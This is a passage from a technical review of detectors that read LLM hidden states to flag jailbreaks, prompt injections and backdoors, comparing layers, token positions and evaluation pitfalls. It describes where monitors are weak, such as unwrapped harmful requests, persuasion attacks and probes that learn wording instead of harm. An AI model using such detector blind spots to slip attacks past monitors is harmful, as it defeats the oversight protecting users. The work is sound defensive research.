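Leong and colleagues' results at the template tokens partly confirm the predicted difference. From the middle layers on, failed attacks looked much more harmful than successful ones. But even failed attacks rarely looked harmful in the early layers, contrary to the idea that signs of harm are already present at these tokens. Kumar and Ahuja's results suggest that the relevant information is still mostly at the instruction tokens in the early layers.

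The prediction that distance scores decline by different amounts at the two positions is still untested. Testing it would require computing the same anomaly score at both tokens and at every layer, and analyzing successful and failed jailbreaks separately.

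## Different attacks stand out at different depths

Min and colleagues ran the same anomaly score on several kinds of jailbreak and found that the layer with the largest deviation differed between them. Optimised suffixes and fixed role-play templates stood out most in the first few layers, whereas harmful requests with no wrapper stood out most near the middle. In explanations of the middle-layer peak, jailbreaks are mostly treated as one kind of prompt.

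### How the fingerprint score combines layers

Their detector, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, starts from the diagonal Mahalanobis distance of the change in the last token's state at each layer, which it calibrates on 200 ordinary prompts. This gives one score s(ℓ) per layer. Typical scores differ from layer to layer, so the detector standardises them:

z(ℓ) = (s(ℓ) − mean of s(ℓ) over ordinary prompts) / standard deviation of s(ℓ) over ordinary prompts

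A second Mahalanobis distance, this time the full version, turns the standardised scores into a single number:

D = √(zᵀ R⁻¹ z)

Here z is the list of standardised scores and R holds their correlations among ordinary prompts, after Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.

Suppose a model had only three layers. Among ordinary prompts, the scores at the early and middle layers have a correlation of 0.8, and the late score varies independently. Ignoring shrinkage, three new prompts would score as follows:

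| Prompt | Early score (z) | Middle score (z) | Late score (z) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, mean and standard deviation | 60, 5 | 64, 4 | 70, 10 | |
| A | 70 (2) | 64 (0) | 70 (0) | 3.3 |
| B | 70 (2) | 72 (2) | 70 (0) | 2.1 |
| C | 60 (0) | 64 (0) | 90 (2) | 2.0 |

For A, D² is 4 / (1 − 0.8²) = 11.1. For B, it is (4 + 4 − 2 × 0.8 × 4) / (1 − 0.8²) = 4.4. C has the largest raw excess, but 20 points is only two standard deviations at the late layer. A threshold of 2.5 would flag only A among these three, and about 10% of ordinary prompts if the scores were normally distributed.

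B is unusual at two layers but scores lower than A because the early and middle scores normally rise together. If the method ignored this correlation, B would score 2.8. The method is most sensitive to deviations that break the usual pattern between layers, such as a jump at one layer that its neighbours don't share. Min and colleagues, however, expect combining the layers to produce a high score when a deviation extends across several correlated layers.

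### Where each kind of prompt deviated most

The tests used 200 prompts with GCG suffixes, 50 DAN prompts, 50 softer role-plays that presented the request as a creative exercise, and 100 harmful requests with no wrapper. The models have between 28 and 48 layers, so the same layer number corresponds to quite different relative depths:

| Prompts | Layers with the largest deviations | Relative depth with 28 layers | Relative depth with 48 layers |
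|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes and DAN | 0–5 | 0.00–0.18 | 0.00–0.10 |
| Softer role-play | 3–12 | 0.11–0.43 | 0.06–0.25 |
| No wrapper | 12–23 | 0.43–0.82 | 0.25–0.48 |

The ranges pool results from several models, so the range for any one model may be narrower.

The layer with the largest deviation isn't always the best one for detection. Suppose ordinary prompts have a mean z of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at every layer. An early layer where attacks average 3 with a standard deviation of 3 would have an AUROC of 0.83, while a middle layer where they average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 would have an AUROC of 0.96. Min and colleagues publish AUROCs by layer for backdoors, but for jailbreaks they show only the three layers with the largest deviations.

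The combined score gave these AUROCs. The table also includes LLMScan's results on the requests without wrappers:

| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 0.927 | 0.955 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| GCG suffixes | 0.864 | 0.912 | 0.976 | 0.972 |
| Softer role-play | 0.896 | 0.968 | 0.923 | 0.979 |
| No wrapper | 0.647 | 0.805 | 0.842 | 0.937 |
| No wrapper, LLMScan | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.981 |
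| False-positive rate of the combined score | 13.0% | 16.5% | 17.0% | 22.0% |

On every model, the combined score was worst at detecting requests without wrappers. The gap between these requests and other attacks was large on Llama-3-8B and small on Qwen2.5-14B. The score detected 92% of them on Qwen2.5-14B, up from 65% on the smaller Qwen model, but it also flagged more ordinary prompts. AUROC was higher on the larger model too, so the improvement didn't come only from a looser threshold. Two sizes of one model family are too few to establish a trend with size.

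All four false-positive rates exceed the 10% target. Min and colleagues attribute this to random variation from calibrating on only 200 prompts. But random variation should also push rates below the target, and only two of their 56 backdoor tests had rates under 10%, which suggests a systematic cause.

One possible cause is how they set the threshold. They score each ordinary prompt after leaving it out of the fit that combines the layers, then place the threshold at the 90th percentile of those scores. But they describe leaving the prompt out only for that fit. If the means and standard deviations in the earlier steps still include it, these prompts will look slightly more ordinary than new ones, and the threshold will be too low.

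### Unusual wording and harmful meaning

The early peak may come from unusual wording and the middle peak from harmful meaning, which fits the usual account of what layers represent. A GCG suffix comes near the end of the message, so the last token's state can change after very little processing. A plain request to build a weapon uses ordinary words in an ordinary order, and only their combined meaning is harmful.

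Trained probes show a similar pattern. At the first layer, Mia and colleagues' probes performed close to chance on plain harmful requests but detected eight of the nine kinds of jailbreak almost perfectly. In their plots, jailbreaks formed identifiable clusters throughout the model, while plain harmful requests partly overlapped with benign prompts, depending on the layer and model. *NeuroBreak* concludes from the rise in probe accuracy with depth that early layers capture limited information about meaning. Its 400 validation prompts are enough to rule out noise as the cause of the rise.

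Llorente-Saguer's angle score fits this pattern less well, because it detected plain AdvBench requests even at the earliest layers. The requests' similar sentence structure may explain this.

Min and colleagues' experiment can't fully separate the two explanations either. The DAN templates could stand out in early layers because they are long, and the plain requests could stand out in middle layers because their topics are rare among the calibration prompts. The researchers checked the effect of length for prompt injections and found that longer additions went with smaller increases in the score, but they report no such check for jailbreaks. If the usual reading is right, harmless requests placed in the DAN templates should still show the early peak, and plain harmless requests on similar topics should not show the middle peak.

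Despite this uncertainty, a designer has to decide what the detector should catch before choosing a layer. In the running example, a detector reading layer 3 might flag the role-play whether it contained the harmful request or a cake recipe. A detector near the middle would be more likely to tell the two apart. The early layer might suit an operator who wants to send every suspicious template to a slower check, but it would be a poor choice for an application where people write fiction.

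This also explains how two studies of similar attacks can recommend different layers without contradicting each other. Zhang and colleagues found that AutoDAN prompts most resembled harmful ones at layers 16 to 20 of a 32-layer model. An anomaly score instead measures how far a prompt is from ordinary ones, and that distance can peak much earlier. For example, the same jailbreak could be furthest from ordinary prompts at layer 3 and most similar to harmful ones at layer 18.

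The type of attack doesn't fully determine the depth at which it stands out. Min and colleagues place prompt injections in the middle layers, between jailbreaks and backdoors, but their detailed results vary with the application. Llama-3-8B deviated most at layers 9, 10 and 13 when they added a text instruction to an email, but at layers 24, 26 and 29 when they added one to a programming question. Both Qwen models also deviated mostly in late layers on the programming questions. A detector tuned to the depth of an attack in one application could therefore miss the attack's strongest signal in another.

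### Changes between layers and running totals

The fingerprint score reads what each layer adds, whereas most probes read the hidden state, which is the running total of those additions. The two can peak at different depths. Suppose a wrapper and a harmful meaning each shift the state along their own direction, and no later layer removes the shift:

| Quantity | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
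|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper, added at this layer | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrapper, total in the state | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmful meaning, added at this layer | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Harmful meaning, total in the state | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

A score based on the changes would detect the wrapper only at layer 1 and harmful meaning mainly at layer 3. A probe on the hidden states could detect the wrapper at any layer, and would detect harmful meaning most easily at layer 4 if the other variation stayed the same size. The middle peak for plain requests is therefore compatible with the plateau that Mia and colleagues' probes reached on Llama-2. For the same reason, a designer whose detector reads hidden states shouldn't simply copy the layer ranges from the fingerprint results.

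Min and colleagues compared their score with 15 other signals on Llama-3-8B and found that it separated backdoor attacks best. The alternatives they name, such as vector lengths, cosine similarities and attention entropy, don't include the same distance applied to the states themselves.

A second objection is that the calibration prompts all come from instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Min and colleagues report that such a set doesn't transfer to emails or programming questions. Some of the early deviation in jailbreaks may therefore occur only because the prompts don't look like short instructions. The harmless test prompts were also similar to the calibration prompts, so an operator whose users paste in stories, logs or long documents could see many more false alarms than the reported 13% to 22%.

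LLMScan's results are near-perfect, but it needs 65 to 113 runs of the model per prompt, while the fingerprint score uses only the run that the model needs anyway. LLMScan measures how the model's predictions change when the model skips a layer, and how attention changes when a dummy token replaces a real one. It then trains a small network on these changes, using labelled examples. On requests without wrappers, its AUROC was higher than the fingerprint score's by 0.34 on Llama-3-8B and by 0.04 on Qwen2.5-14B.

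Min and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain the signal of harm and that their score detects it only weakly in smaller models. This is plausible, and it suggests that the weak results for unwrapped requests come more from the scoring method than from the model. But LLMScan measures the effects of interventions, so its success doesn't show which layer's state contains the information. LLMScan was also trained and tested on the same kinds of harmful and ordinary prompts, so it may have partly learned differences in topic or style.

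### Does combining layers help?

Researchers combined anomaly scores across layers before applying the idea to jailbreaks. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) tested it on BERT-style text classifiers, using about 180 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. The best layer for detecting unfamiliar text varied with the kind of text and was rarely the last.

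The researchers scored each text at every layer, then fitted a second anomaly detector to the lists of layer scores for familiar texts. One version, an isolation forest, makes random splits in the data and treats a point as unusual if a few splits are enough to isolate it. Another, a rank-based depth, measures how near a point lies to the edge of the familiar points along many random directions. The average AUROCs were:

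| How the method combines layers | Mahalanobis score at each layer | Cosine score at each layer |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Mean of the layer scores | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Mahalanobis distance over the layer scores | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Isolation forest | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Rank-based depth | 0.81 | 0.99 |

The best combination even outperformed a hypothetical detector that always used whichever single layer worked best, but its margin may partly reflect luck because the researchers tried many combinations. A plain mean of Mahalanobis scores did badly, probably because their size differs between layers and the largest dominate. Standardising each layer first, as the fingerprint method does, should reduce this problem. Cosine scores always lie between −1 and 1, and their mean did about as well as the last layer.

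The closest match to the fingerprint method is the Mahalanobis distance over Mahalanobis scores, which did slightly worse than the last layer alone. The match is loose because these classifiers had labelled classes, the scores used hidden states instead of changes, and the unfamiliar texts weren't attacks. Still, it shows that combining layers doesn't guarantee an improvement.

Min and colleagues compared their combined score with a single layer only on backdoors. They chose the third layer from the end of each model:

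| Model | Backdoor attacks missed, one layer | Backdoor attacks missed, all layers | False positives, one layer | False positives, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.7% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 0.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.2% | 6.8% | 10.7% | 15.6% |

Combining layers made a large difference only on Qwen2.5-7B, where many backdoors stood out well before the monitored layer. It also raised the false-positive rate on every model, which would have lowered the miss rate somewhat on its own. Jailbreaks deviate most in early layers, so the natural comparison is with a single layer near the start, but nobody has published that test for this score. The main reason to use all layers against jailbreaks is therefore that defenders don't know in advance which kind of attack will arrive. A monitor at one fixed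 layer is also easier for an attacker to defeat than one that covers many.

### SALLIE's bands of layers

*SALLIE* combines layers more simply, using labelled examples. At each layer, the detector finds the training prompts whose last-token states are most similar to the new prompt's and computes the share that are attacks. It then averages these shares over a band of layers. Suppose that, of the five nearest neighbours, four are attacks at one layer, three at a second and one at a third. The shares are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and their average is 0.53. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.65 for text on Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, so the prompt would pass, although the first layer alone would have flagged it.

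The researchers tried five bands for each model, separately for text and for images, and kept the one that missed the fewest attacks while flagging at most 0.1% of harmless validation prompts:

| Model | Number of layers | Band for text | Band for images | F1 on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 0–16 | 8–16 | 0.90 |
| Phi-3.5 | 32 | 0–15 | 8–15 | 0.79 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 24 | 12–23 | 18–23 | 0.57 |

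The paper describes these as mostly middle layers, but the text bands cover the first half of two models and the second half of the third. The validation data may have influenced the choice of layers. About 98% of the harmless validation texts were exam questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and even early layers could distinguish their format from that of a jailbreak.

The F1 scores also don't show the balance between missed attacks and false alarms, which varied widely. On text, Phi-3.5 missed 34% of attacks and flagged 0.5% of harmless prompts, while SmolVLM2 missed 60% and flagged 0.2%. In a revised set of results, Gemma-3's F1 on text fell to 0.85, with 23% of attacks missed and 6% of harmless prompts flagged. About two thirds of the text attacks were prompt injections. The rest were plain questions from StrongREJECT, of which Phi-3.5 missed 39%. The text test may therefore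 have included few or no requests wrapped in a jailbreak prompt.

*SALLIE* includes no test of its neighbour score at one layer against the same score over a band. The revised paper instead compares it with RCS-KCD, a method that learns a new projection of the hidden states and reads the single layer that does best on validation data. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless prompts passed, on text and images together. The figures for the band come from the published counts:

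| Model | SALLIE's band | RCS-KCD at one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The band did better on two models and about equally well on the third. Some of the difference may come from the learned projection, whose results were unstable. For text prompts on Gemma-3, three training runs that differed only in random seed gave F1 scores of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.32.

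Another detector in the comparison, PIShield, uses logistic regression at a single layer, in this case layer 1 of Qwen2.5-7B, chosen using validation data. On the test set it caught 91% of attacks, but only 57% of its alarms were correct, slightly below the 60% it would have got by flagging every prompt. PIShield can't read images, which made up a large part of the test, so this result doesn't show that layer 1 is a bad choice for text. It also doesn't show how much a band of layers would have helped, because the two detectors differed in model and classifier as well as in layers.

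## Choosing a layer and position that hold up on new prompts

PIShield read layer 1 because that layer did best on validation data. Most detector designers choose a layer in a similar way, by scoring several layers on a set of prompts and keeping the best. The choice depends on the scoring method and the prompts, and a layer that does best on one set may do badly on another.

### Rules for choosing a layer

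Bajwa and Poesio computed a cross-validated AUROC at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and chose the earliest layer with the highest value. They made this choice using only training data, so it couldn't inflate their results on the evaluation sets.

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, look for the largest standardised gap between harmless and harmful prompts. Their detector, FrameShield, uses a small trained network to split a hidden state into two vectors, one for the request's goal and one for its framing, the way the prompt presents that goal. It then takes the framing vectors of about 1,200 harmless prompts and discards the directions that account for 80% of their variation. A new prompt's anomaly score is its distance along the remaining directions. Like Min and colleagues, Farzam and colleagues rely on directions in which ordinary prompts hardly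 vary.

To choose a layer, they score 125 harmless and 125 harmful prompts at each candidate layer and compute Cohen's d:

d(ℓ) = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / standard deviation of the scores within each group

Suppose the group means are 40 and 52 at layer 18, where the standard deviation is 8, and 100 and 124 at layer 28, where it is 24. The gap between the means is twice as large at layer 28, but d is 1.5 at layer 18 and 1.0 at layer 28, so the rule picks layer 18. With 125 prompts in each group, a d of 1.5 has a standard error of about 0.14, so small differences in d between layers may be due to chance.

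Farzam and colleagues search only the second half of each model, reasoning that early layers mostly represent surface features. So their rule can't select an early layer even if one works best. It also requires training a separate network for each layer, and these networks train more slowly on layers near the input. A large d at a layer may therefore partly reflect how well that layer's network trained.

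*TrajGuard*, which monitors the reply as the model writes it, uses distance to a boundary instead. At each layer, its designers fit a region to the hidden states of plain harmful requests and set the boundary at the Mahalanobis distance that contains 90% of them. They then move each jailbreak's state x in a random direction u until it leaves the region:

r* = the smallest r for which distance(x + r · u) > R

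R is the distance of the boundary from the centre. The method keeps the eight layers with the smallest median r*, computed on jailbreaks that share no prompts or templates with the test set so that the choice of layers isn't tuned to the test attacks.

This rule has its own weakness because it uses no harmless prompts. A jailbreak that already lies outside the harmful region has an r* of zero, so a layer where most jailbreaks no longer resemble harmful requests would rank first. The distance r is also measured in each layer's own units, which favours layers whose hidden states have small norms, often the early ones. The paper's ablations change the trigger, the averaging window and the model that checks each alarm, but not the layers, so they don't show how much the rule helps.

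| Rule | Harmless prompts needed | Attack prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cross-validated AUROC | labelled training set | labelled training set |
| Largest standardised gap (FrameShield) | 125 | 125 |
| Smallest distance to a boundary (*TrajGuard*) | none | plain harmful requests and separate jailbreaks |
| Last layer or a fixed middle band | none | none |

A fixed band of layers avoids the search, but the best band can differ between models. SALLIE's best bands for text covered the first half of two models and the second half of a third. The other rules for choosing a layer all need attack prompts, so an anomaly detector that uses one of these rules no longer works without labelled attacks.

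### The chosen layer against the last one

Farzam and colleagues also tested FrameShield on the last layer of each model, which requires no search. They then repeated the comparison on categories of harmful goal that they had left out when fitting the detector. The table shows accuracy:

| Model | Familiar goals, last layer | Familiar goals, chosen layer | New goals, last layer | New goals, chosen layer |
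|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

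Choosing a layer raised average accuracy by more than 0.08 on familiar goals but by less than 0.02 on new ones. Results for individual models changed even more. The chosen layer did best on Qwen2.5-7B with familiar goals, but fell below the last layer with new ones. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, it scored below the last layer with familiar goals but above it with new ones, by 0.11 and 0.16 respectively.

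Measured by F1, the chosen layer led by about 0.03 on average for familiar goals, but the last layer did better for new goals on all eight models, by an average of 0.12. Accuracy and F1 can rank two detectors differently when one misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. Farzam and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile to aim for 5% false alarms, but they don't report each layer's actual rate, so we can't tell from their results which layer detects more attacks on new goals.

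### Picking the best of 32 layers by chance

A search over layers can also produce a winner when no layer is better than the others. Imagine a probe that is right 90% of the time at every layer, and a test set of 200 prompts. Chance alone will put some layers above 90% and some below. If the errors are roughly normal, the best score averages

best ≈ p + c · √(1 − ρ) · √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the true accuracy, n is the number of prompts, and ρ is the correlation between the errors at different layers. The constant c is the expected maximum of several random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 2.07 for 32 draws and 2.67 for 160, the number needed for 32 layers at five token positions.

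| Test prompts | Layers and positions tried | Best score, independent errors | Best score, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32 | 94.4% | 91.4% |
| 200 | 160 | 95.7% | 91.8% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 92.0% | 90.6% |
| 1,000 | 160 | 92.5% | 90.8% |

If errors at different layers were independent, the same layer would score best on a second test set only about once in 32 times. Errors at neighbouring layers usually overlap heavily, so the last column is more realistic. An inflation of one or two points is small, but many published differences between layers are no larger.

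Measurements of this bias vary. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026), a study of models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on the test set instead of on validation data raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it changed whether the best layer appeared to beat the output layer. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed 12 layers of each model and found an average inflation of only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

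The brain recordings may show a larger effect because people differ. One test set contained recordings from only four subjects, so a layer that suited other people could easily fail on those four. Similarly, a thousand jailbreak prompts from four attack methods provide a lot of evidence about those methods but much less about a fifth.

*PRISM* (2026) warns that an ordinary confidence interval for one layer doesn't account for the layer having been picked from many. Its validation set for Qwen contained only two unsafe responses, both from the same scenario.

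Nested cross-validation removes the bias without wasting data. The designer splits the prompts into several parts, chooses a layer using all but one of them, scores that layer once on the part left out, and repeats this for every part. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used this method to check its choice of how many dimensions a probe should read. The ordinary score was 0.005 higher than the nested score on one model and 0.026 lower on another, so the choice hadn't noticeably inflated the ordinary score.

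Separate validation data doesn't guarantee a good layer, though. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a validation procedure selected layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two probes, and both probes were weak or close to chance on most of the other tests.

### Test prompts from the same datasets

A test set that is correctly separated from the training data can still overstate a detector's performance if both come from the same sources. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless text. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on official test sets. When Fomin instead left out one whole dataset at a time and tested the probe on it, AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop from cross-validation was 8.0 to 16.5 points.

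A probe can get the label right just by recognising the source dataset, because six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. A classifier trained to name the source dataset from the raw hidden states was right 89% of the time.

Fomin's results also show that average accuracy is a poor guide to the best layer and position. Averaged over all the left-out datasets, accuracy was 82.3% at layer 27 and 81.8% at layer 31, the last layer. But on HarmBench, the layer-31 probe caught 65% of prompts at the final prompt token and only 43% at the last token of the user's message. On a set of prompt injections in emails, it caught only 29% at the final prompt token and 71% at the last token of the user's message.

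The refusal signal could explain this result. Chat models refuse many plain HarmBench requests, and the upcoming refusal is detectable at the final prompt token. An instruction hidden in an email is less likely to cause a refusal. Fomin didn't test this explanation, but the result fits the difference that Zhao, Huang and colleagues found between the two positions.

### What probes learn instead of harm

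A smooth layer curve with a high peak may not mean that a model recognises harm at that depth. *False Sense of Security* describes several controls that test whether it does, using probes on the last token's state in the last layer.

The first control is a naive Bayes classifier that uses only counts of words and short phrases, not hidden states. Its accuracy on the same datasets was between 0.84 and 1.00, and usually above 0.95, while the probes scored above 0.98. Because word counts alone do nearly as well in most cases, the probes' scores on these datasets can't show that they have found anything deeper than wording.

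For the second control, GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that recognises harm should pass these. The researchers then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions, changing the sentence structure but keeping the meaning. The table shows accuracy for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set:

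| Model | Test prompts from | Original harmful prompts flagged | Harmless rewrites passed | Paraphrased rewrites passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
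| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The probes flagged roughly three quarters of the harmless rewrites, but far fewer once the phrasing changed. They had mostly learned the phrasing of instructions in the harmful datasets. They had also learned trigger words, since they flagged 40% to 80% of harmless XSTest questions, such as how to kill a Python process.

The probes may also have reacted to odd wording in some of the rewrites. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that resemble the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Odd wording is unlikely to explain failures on this scale, but a cleaner test would use rewrites that people might type.

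The training data caused the failure more than the models did. When the researchers asked the same three models whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. That information was available to the probes, but training did not require them to use it, because phrasing alone was enough to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in their training sets. The prompts in each of Han and colleagues' matched training pairs share a sentence structure, which removes that shortcut.

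Because of these shortcuts, a designer who relies on results from familiar data can also choose a layer that does worse on new prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the middle layer beat the last layer by 0.1 points on familiar data, but lost to it by 10 points on AdvBench, a dataset that was not in the training data.

### Curves from untrained models

Another control is to run the same probe on a model with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing about harm, but its hidden states still depend on the words in the prompt. Attention at the last token takes a rough average of the earlier tokens' vectors. This average roughly encodes how often each word appears, so a probe can use it to separate two datasets if their vocabularies differ enough.

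This happened in the Olmo 3 7B experiment, which used harmful prompts from BeaverTails and harmless ones from Alpaca. AUROC was high at all 39 training stages tested.

Rewording the test prompts lowered the early AUROC to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm but left it near the maximum for violence and privacy violations. On the structure-preserving rewrites from *False Sense of Security*, AUROC started close to chance in the untrained model and rose roughly in step with training. On the paraphrased rewrites, the early AUROC was high again because sentence form again differed between the harmful and harmless prompts.

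An untrained model can even produce a layer curve with the same shape as a trained model's. One of Jeon and colleagues' brain-recording models had a clear peak at an early stage, and the same architecture with random weights had the same peak. Someone looking only at the trained model could have concluded that it had learned to represent the task at that stage.

A probe must do better on the trained model than on an untrained, randomly initialized one, but this doesn't prove that it detects harm. Training also teaches a model to represent genre, tone and formatting, which could account for the improvement.

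### Attacks that the probe has not seen

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer between attacks on a much larger scale than most layer studies. Its dataset contains 10,800 jailbreak attempts, covering 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. Every prompt asks for something harmful, and the probe predicts from the final prompt token whether the attack will succeed.

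When training and test data included the same attack methods, probes that averaged the hidden states of all layers were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on two others. Accuracy at single layers rose slightly with depth. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn. Mean accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and probe type, and was often no better than guessing.

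Even these figures may overstate how well the probes work. The strongest attack on Gemma-7B succeeded about 35% of the time, so if each test included all 300 attempts, as the reported sample sizes suggest, always predicting failure would be right at least about 65% of the time. The three types of probe averaged between 47% and 61% accuracy. A badly placed threshold could explain part of this shortfall, and AUROC would have shown whether it did.

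Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. Chua and colleagues similarly find that DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack suppress different signals. However, Kirch and colleagues' conclusion applies to predicting compliance, and a probe for harmful content at the last instruction token might transfer better. Kirch and colleagues also don't report results for left-out attacks by layer, so it is unclear whether the late layers that did slightly better on familiar attacks would do better on new ones.

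### A fairer comparison

These failures suggest testing every layer and position on the same prompts and publishing which prompts each layer-position pair missed. Two pairs with the same accuracy may miss different attacks, in which case combining them could help.

Harmful and harmless prompts should also have the same length and wording. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) offers a model for this from research on whether language models recognise tests. Its authors matched the lengths of the two classes, then trained probes on data in which both classes contained formal benchmark questions and casual ones. For jailbreaks, the equivalent is to cross the request with the wrapper, as in this invented example:

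| Prompt | Score at layer 3 | Score at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe, no role-play | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmful request, no role-play | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Cake recipe in the role-play | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Harmful request in the role-play | 3.2 | 2.6 |

Assume the scores in each row have a standard deviation of 1. A typical test set contains only the first and last rows, and on those layer 3 has a higher AUROC than layer 16 (0.99 against 0.97). On the last two rows, layer 16 has an AUROC of 0.90, while layer 3 falls to 0.56 because it was detecting the role-play.

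Farzam and colleagues' dataset comes close to this design. It puts harmless goals into the framings of jailbreaks, such as a film script about a character who protects their work from piracy. FrameShield is meant to detect framing alone, so it shouldn't separate harmless from harmful goals that share a framing. But on Llama-3-8B, the goal accounted for 18% of the variation in the framing vector and the framing for only 22%, so the detector could also be responding to the goal.

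For each layer and position, the tester should report the probe's score alongside two baseline scores, one from the same probe on an untrained copy of the model and one from a word-count classifier. If all three scores are equally high, the test is too easy to rank layers.

Whole families of attack should stay out of both training and layer selection. With six families, the tester can choose a layer using five, score it once on the sixth, and rotate. The average over families may still hide a serious gap:

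| Layer | Suffix attacks caught | Role-plays caught | Persuasion caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 98% | 55% | 84% |
| B | 85% | 83% | 80% | 83% |

Layer A detects jailbreaks better on average, but it is weak against persuasion, and an attacker who discovers this will use persuasion every time. Comparing layers by the attack family each one detects worst would favor layer B.

Finally, the tester should compare detection rates at the same false-positive rate, because these can differ widely even when AUROC is the same. Suppose scores are normally distributed, and harmless prompts have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If attacks have a mean of 1.8 and the same standard deviation, AUROC is 0.90 and a threshold with 1% false positives catches 30% of attacks. If attacks have a mean of 2.9 and a standard deviation of 2, AUROC is still 0.90, but the same threshold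 catches 61% of attacks.

Measuring such a low rate takes many harmless prompts. With 300, a true rate of 1% could easily be measured as anything from 0% to 2%. With 10,000, the margin of error shrinks to about 0.2 percentage points.

Harmless prompts that sound risky need a separate test, since a threshold that works on everyday requests may flag too many of them. *TrajGuard* set its threshold to flag at most 0.5% of harmless replies. On a mix of XSTest questions and ordinary Alpaca instructions, the monitor alone raised the false-positive rate by 18.4 points. The increase fell to about one point when the monitored model judged each alarm before the system stopped a reply.

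### Testing the running example

For the role-play with a harmful request at positions 141 to 160, the tester would need at least four variations. One puts a 20-token cake recipe in the request's place. Another drops the sentence about a numbered list, a third extends the role-play to 1,000 tokens, and the last uses a second model on which the attack fails. Each candidate reading then has a different burden of proof:

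| Reading | What it has to show |
|---|---|
| Layer 3, last instruction token (210) | higher scores for the harmful request than for the cake recipe in the same role-play, and a clear lead over the untrained model |
| Layer 16, last instruction token (210) | detection 50 tokens after the request, with or without the formatting sentence |
| Layer 16, final prompt token (215) | detection on the model that complies as well as on the model that refuses |
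| Layer 28, final prompt token (215) | the same, without flagging harmless questions that the model wrongly refuses |
| Layer 16, mean over the message | the same detection rate in the 1,000-token version, with the threshold unchanged |
| Layer 16, highest 16-token average | a peak on the harmful request that the cake recipe doesn't produce, and few false alarms on long harmless stories |
| Several layers combined | more attacks caught than the best single layer, chosen on the same prompts |

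These comparisons need more than one role-play. Combining each of ten role-plays with the same 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests would give 1,000 prompts, with the same wrappers in both classes. The tester could choose the layer and position using seven of the role-plays and keep the other three for the final score. Suffixes, persuasion and code-based attacks would need their own sets, because success on three new role-plays is weak evidence of success on a different kind of wrapper.
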